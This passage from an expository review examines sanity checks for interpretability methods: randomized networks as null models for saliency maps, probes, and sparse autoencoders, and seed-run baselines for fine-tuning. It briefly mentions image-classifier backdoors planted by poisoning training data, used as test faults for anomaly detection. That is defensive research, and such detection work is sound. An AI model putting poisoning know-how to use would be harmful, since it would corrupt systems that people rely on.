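The group tested the two measures themselves by adding random noise to 5, 10 or 30 percent of the networks' weights, and both scores fell as the damage grew. A separate score for how well the maps predict the effect of hiding pixels hardly changed, because a map can be faithful to a damaged network.

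### Thirty thousand small networks

In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) compared networks with differences that arise in ordinary training. They took 30,000 small convolutional networks from an existing collection whose creators had randomly varied settings such as the optimizer and the activation function, while keeping the architecture and random seed the same. For each setting, the group measured how much changing it altered a network's predictions and its saliency maps.

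They measured both changes in the same way. For two predictions or two maps a and b, the difference is

k(a, a) − 2k(a, b) + k(b, b), with k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²).

Since k(a, a) is 1, the difference is 0 for identical maps and approaches 2 for very different ones. The group then correlated the changes in predictions with the changes in maps. Their ideal case was an "explanation" that repeats the prediction, which gives a correlation of 1.

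The correlations for the gradient and Integrated Gradients were moderate and tended to rise with network accuracy, though they dropped in the top 1 percent. Karimi and colleagues then shuffled the predictions and recomputed the maps to estimate how much of a setting's influence on the maps passes through the prediction. For every method, the gap from the ideal case widened as networks became more accurate. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence did not pass through the prediction. They note that Grad-CAM had "arguably 'passed'" the randomization check, yet its correlation was worse.

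The ideal case is probably not what we should want. The two husky networks make the same predictions, but one relies on fur and the other on snow, so a good method should give them different maps. This measure counts that difference against the method, because it treats the difference as an influence that bypasses the prediction. The problem should be worst among the most accurate networks, because their predictions differ least. A weak correlation can therefore mean either that the maps contain irrelevant variation or that they show differences in reasoning that the predictions do not reveal.

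The networks were also tiny, with three convolutional layers and 4,970 weights and biases. The researchers set negative scores to zero to treat all the methods alike, but Integrated Gradients needs those negative scores. Their results are stronger evidence that training settings affect the maps than that any of the four methods is bad.

### Weights borrowed from another task

The simplest alternative to random weights is to load weights from a network trained for a different purpose. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023) did this in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* to test S-RISE, a version of RISE for face recognition. S-RISE weights each mask by the network's similarity score between the masked face and a second face, instead of by a class score. They replaced the face network's weights with those of a ResNet trained on other vision tasks. The new maps looked like nonsense, and they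 concluded that S-RISE "fully relies" on the trained recognition model.

Borrowed weights are more plausible than random ones because they come from training on real data. But an engineer who accidentally loaded either kind would notice the model's errors without a map.

The conclusion is also too strong. Lu and Ebrahimi judged a few example maps by eye and did not measure how similar the maps were. S-RISE takes only similarity scores from the network, so we would expect the map to change when those scores do. If the borrowed network's scores hardly depend on which part of the face is hidden, all the patterns get nearly the same weight, and the map shows little more than where the patterns happened to fall. A more demanding test would use weights from a second face-recognition network that is equally accurate but relies on different parts of the face.

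### Obstacles to using trained networks

The implausibility objection mostly does not apply to comparisons between trained networks, but these comparisons require networks already known to be normal. A buyer of a single network has no such networks for comparison, and someone who has trained 12 normal ones could simply deploy one of them or compare their predictions with those of the suspect network. Denain and Steinhardt expect the problem to be worse for large new models, which may differ from any older reference set in many harmless ways. They suggest comparing a model with a specification of how it should behave, but do not develop the idea.

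Their reference networks were also unusually alike. In practice, normal networks differ in architecture and training settings as well as in seed, and this extra variation would increase the denominator of the anomaly score and hide more faults.

The researcher also has to choose the faults, which may be quite different from real ones. Half of the backdoors came from poisoning 30 to 50 percent of the training images, which Denain and Steinhardt admit is less stealthy than a real attack. None of the 24 networks had learned to rely on something that occurs naturally in the photographs, such as the snow around huskies.

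Finally, a difference that a computer can measure may be of no use to a person. The anomaly score averages over 50 images and compares each map with maps from 12 other networks, while a doctor or an engineer usually looks at one map from one network. Even a high score does not identify what is wrong. In the 2020 user study, participants relied mainly on wrong labels to reject a network with a random output layer.

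## Randomized networks as baselines for language-model interpretability

Comparing trained networks requires training several of them, while a random network takes almost no compute to make. A random network can also be useful without being deployable. A placebo shows how many patients in a drug trial recover without the drug, even though no doctor would prescribe it as a treatment. Similarly, a random network can serve as a null model that shows what results an interpretability method produces when the network has learned nothing.

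A researcher with a null model tests whether a method scores higher on the trained network than it usually does on random ones, whereas the model-randomization check compares two explanations. Much of the work with null models concerns the internal activations of language models rather than saliency maps.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was common at the time, which didn't correct for multiple comparisons, found places in the salmon's brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situation. If someone tests 10,000 places that contain only noise, about 500 will look significant at the 5 percent level.

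Méloux and colleagues deliberately repeated this mistake with a BERT whose weights were all random. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, reduced each layer's activations to their main directions of variation, and correlated each direction with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5 percent level, though the group doesn't expect them to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

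They consider this the easy case. In harder cases, a method's result on a random network is far above chance, and no correction will remove it.

### From random networks to a p-value

Probes often produce such results. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as sentiment, from the activations of one layer. If the probe is accurate, she may conclude that the network represents the property. Méloux and colleagues propose testing this conclusion by training the same kind of probe on B random networks and calculating

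p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

For example, suppose a probe on a trained network classifies 80 percent of 1,000 sentences correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the probe is 19 standard deviations above chance. Suppose also that probes on 100 random networks average 76 percent, and that nine of them reach 80 percent or more. Then p = (1 + 9)/101, or about 0.10, so the trained network's result is not significant when compared with random networks.

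The formula adds 1 because it counts the trained network as one of the group. If training made no difference, a trained network ranked with 100 random ones would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places, so it would come first by chance once in 101 times. The smallest possible p is therefore 0.0099 with 100 random networks and 0.048 with 20.

The group ran the test on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained network did far better than guessing. However, none did significantly better than probes on random networks, although the gap grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks.

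The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160m. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word). The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates, and the activations after the last random layer still explained about 38 percent. The trained layers explained slightly more than the embeddings, and by the last layer they were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

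Random networks do well at these tasks because they preserve much of the input. Even when the embeddings are random, "terrible" has the same vector each time it occurs, so a probe can learn that sentences containing this vector tend to be negative. The probe is accurate, but its accuracy doesn't come from anything the network learned.

The test did not detect that BERT had learned anything about sentiment, but BERT may still have done so. Applying the test to every layer also creates a multiple-comparisons problem. BERT has 12 layers, so a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.0042 for each layer, which takes at least 239 random networks.

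### Milder null models

Randomizing every weight is the most drastic option. Méloux and colleagues list several others, and each keeps different things fixed.

| Null model | What stays the same | What a clearly better result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | The finding needs no training |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also the learned embeddings | The finding comes from the embeddings alone |
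| One block of layers re-initialized | All other trained weights | The finding does not need this block |
| Activations randomly rotated | Distances and angles between activations | The finding does not depend on particular units |
| Partly trained network | Everything learned up to that point | The finding was already there earlier in training |
| Labels shuffled | The whole trained network | The probe could have fitted any labels |

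Some of these baselines suit only certain claims. Rotating the activations is useful for testing a claim about a single unit, because it mixes that unit with all the others. But it can't show that a linear probe's finding is real, because the probe can undo the rotation and its accuracy would be about the same.

The results of re-initializing one block are harder to interpret. Later blocks receive inputs unlike those in training, so a finding may disappear because these inputs disrupt them rather than because the re-initialized block produced it. A finding may also survive because information can bypass the block, as it did through the skip connections in ResNets.

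Binder and colleagues' objection applies more to some of these null models than to others. A partly trained network is a plausible model, and shuffling the probe's labels doesn't change the network.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

With a probe, the researcher must choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding candidate properties without choosing them first. It is a small network that a researcher trains on the activations of one layer of a language model. One half, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector as

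x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each entry of z is called a latent and has its own direction d. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept, such as legal language.

There may be tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. It reads passages where a latent is active and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other passages, and the accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

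A researcher can randomize either the language model or the autoencoder, and the two checks test different things. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model and trained the autoencoders as usual. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In one version, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they randomized everything except the trained embeddings, and in a third, they used Pythia's weights from before training.

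On the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The smallest random models had relatively low scores, so the metric responds to training in some settings. Heap and colleagues also mention two earlier studies that found clear differences, one on single-layer transformers and the other on transformers trained on chess games.

The control condition helps explain the overlap. It used the fully trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so "bank" had no fixed representation. The scores fell almost to chance, even though networks with random weights scored well as long as each token had a consistent vector. This suggests that a high score can come largely from the text itself.

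This may be partly because random layers preserve sparse structure. If x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of concepts, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same sparse list still describes the activations. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments the group found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They don't claim to know which effect matters more.

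The latents of the trained and random models did differ in what activated them. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, but in the random ones it tended to stay low, so their latents mostly detected one or a few tokens. However, the control condition had the highest entropy even though its latents were close to meaningless, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstract concepts.

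An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title identifies the metrics as the problem, which fits the results better. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs a simple computation, and that an autoencoder may describe it correctly. The comparison with the dead salmon is therefore imperfect, because a random transformer does contain information about the words in its input, while the salmon had no reaction to the photographs for the scanner to detect.

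### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder and kept the language model unchanged. Every comparison concerns the same trained model, so the implausibility objection doesn't apply. Hedström and colleagues had used a similar control for saliency maps by including random numbers among the attribution methods.

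The group compared normal autoencoders with three restricted kinds, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. The first has a frozen decoder, whose directions keep their random starting values while the encoder learns. The second has a frozen encoder, so only the thresholds and the decoder learn, and random weights largely determine when each latent is active. The third has a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

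The table shows two of the four measures. Explained variance is 1 if the autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing their average. The editing score measures whether changing the latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language people speak there. The rows come from two autoencoder designs, and the editing scores cover several levels of sparsity.

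| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing score | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues write in their abstract that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", but on these measures only the soft-frozen decoder does, and the completely frozen versions are clearly worse.

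The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that started at right angles to a real feature of the model could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal, and its good results don't show that random directions are enough.

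The other two measures are harder to defend. One tests whether a probe can recognize a concept, such as a text's topic, from a single latent. At one level of sparsity, the frozen decoder and the normal autoencoder both scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. The other measure is the interpretability score, on which the soft-frozen decoder got 0.88 and the normal autoencoder 0.90. With a frozen encoder, about 30 percent of the latents still scored above 0.7.

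They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, mostly the common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent. This is stronger evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, because the right features are known here.

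Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of autoencoders themselves. They suggest that a new design should clearly beat the frozen versions before anyone claims it has found real features.

### Training runs as a null model

To learn what a particular stage of training changed, researchers can use a more plausible null model. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished language model further on a narrower task. They compared the change from the original model to the fine-tuned one with the differences between repeated fine-tuning runs that used different random seeds. Denain and Steinhardt had used networks with different seeds as a similar reference for image classifiers.

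Chen and colleagues ran 500 prompts through Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights. They used trained autoencoders to record which latents in layer 14 were active together with latents in layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two models is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of their sets of pairs, which is the number of pairs they share divided by the number that occur in either.

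Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Four such runs with different seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. Those four runs and a fifth were 0.057 to 0.062 from the original model. Fine-tuning thus replaced about 300 of the 10,000 pairs, and changing the seed replaced about 180. The main fine-tuned model fell 17.8 standard deviations below the typical similarity between runs.

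This z cannot be converted into a tiny p-value, because the six distances between the four runs share runs and so are not independent. Chen and colleagues prove that if the original model were just like another run, the probability that all k runs would differ more from it than from each other would be at most 1/(k + 1). The test with random networks has the same minimum p-value. Four runs can therefore give no better than p ≤ 0.2, however large the difference. With 20 runs, all 20 were outside the range, which gives p ≤ 1/21.

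The results for other kinds of training were less clear. Light reinforcement learning moved the model no further than a change of seed did, though it may still have had an effect, since a change shared by all the runs could be just as small. For DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the number of runs outside the range at first seemed to rise with more training, from zero to two to four out of four. When the group rebuilt all the graphs on one type of graphics processor, the counts became three, one and three, and the group withdrew the claim. A null model is therefore useful only if researchers process it exactly as they process the model under study.

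They also replaced the trained autoencoder with random directions, matching the number of latents and how many were active. Supervised fine-tuning stood out about as much with the random directions (z = −16.4) as with the trained autoencoder (z = −15.9). Both values use the reinforcement-learning runs as the reference, which is why neither equals −17.8. The control used only one set of random directions.

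Korznikov and colleagues treated a random tool's good performance as a problem, but it is reassuring for Chen and colleagues, who claim only that the activations changed. A change that also appears through random directions does not depend on the choice of autoencoder. Chen and colleagues would need the trained autoencoder to say which concepts changed.

They also did not find that fine-tuning had built a new mechanism. Corrupting the latents that appeared only in the fine-tuned model's graph changed that model's output 12 times as much, on average, as corrupting matched random latents. But at two of the three graph sizes, these latents mattered less in the fine-tuned model than in the original, relative to latents found only in the original model's graph. If fine-tuning had built a mechanism around them, one would expect them to matter more. At the third size, the test failed a quality requirement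 they had set in advance.

### What beating a random network proves

The objection that nobody deploys a random network is much weaker here. When a researcher claims that training produced some finding, the natural comparison is an untrained network, whether or not anyone would use it. The random network's poor performance causes only a practical problem. Heap and colleagues note that one common measure, how much of the language model's accuracy remains when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations, is meaningless for a network that had no accuracy to begin with.

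However, beating a random baseline rules out very little. In the original Qwen3-1.7B, Chen and colleagues found that 1 percent of the active latents in layer 22 received 42.7 percent of the total connection weight. When they randomly reassigned the connection weights, the share fell to 33.0 percent, about 20 standard deviations lower. After reinforcement learning, the share was 42.9 percent. Someone who compared only the later model with the random baseline could easily conclude that reinforcement learning had created a pattern that was already there.

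The same limit applies to claims about how one network works. Suppose one language model judges film reviews by single words such as "terrible", while another also accounts for negation. Sentiment probes might do far better on both models than on random networks, and a user still wouldn't know which kind of model she had.

Méloux and colleagues give a small example in which even complete knowledge of a network's ordinary behaviour isn't enough. The input X is 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To explain the output, one selects the units that matter and sets the others to 0.

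| Explanation | Normal output | Output if we set A to 1 | Output if we set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real network | X | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |
| A only | X | 1 | X |
| B only | X | X | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three explanations reproduce the normal output perfectly, so comparing that output with that of random networks could not give a reason to prefer one of them. Méloux and colleagues consider this ambiguity a deeper problem than false positives on random networks.

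They also respond to people who think that the failures come from particular methods and that better ones will fix them. They reply that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. To those who judge an explanation by its usefulness, they answer that a test of usefulness also needs a null model. That seems too general. A company that only wants to flag negative reviews can use a probe that works equally well on a random network, although it would have no reason to pay for the trained one. The company needs the comparison with a random network when it claims to know something about the model.

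Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose choosing between explanations partly by their simplicity. In the example, this criterion would favour "A only" and "B only" equally over the correct answer. Setting each unit to 1 in turn identifies the correct answer, as the last two columns show. In a large language model, several routes may produce the same output only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions would distinguish them.
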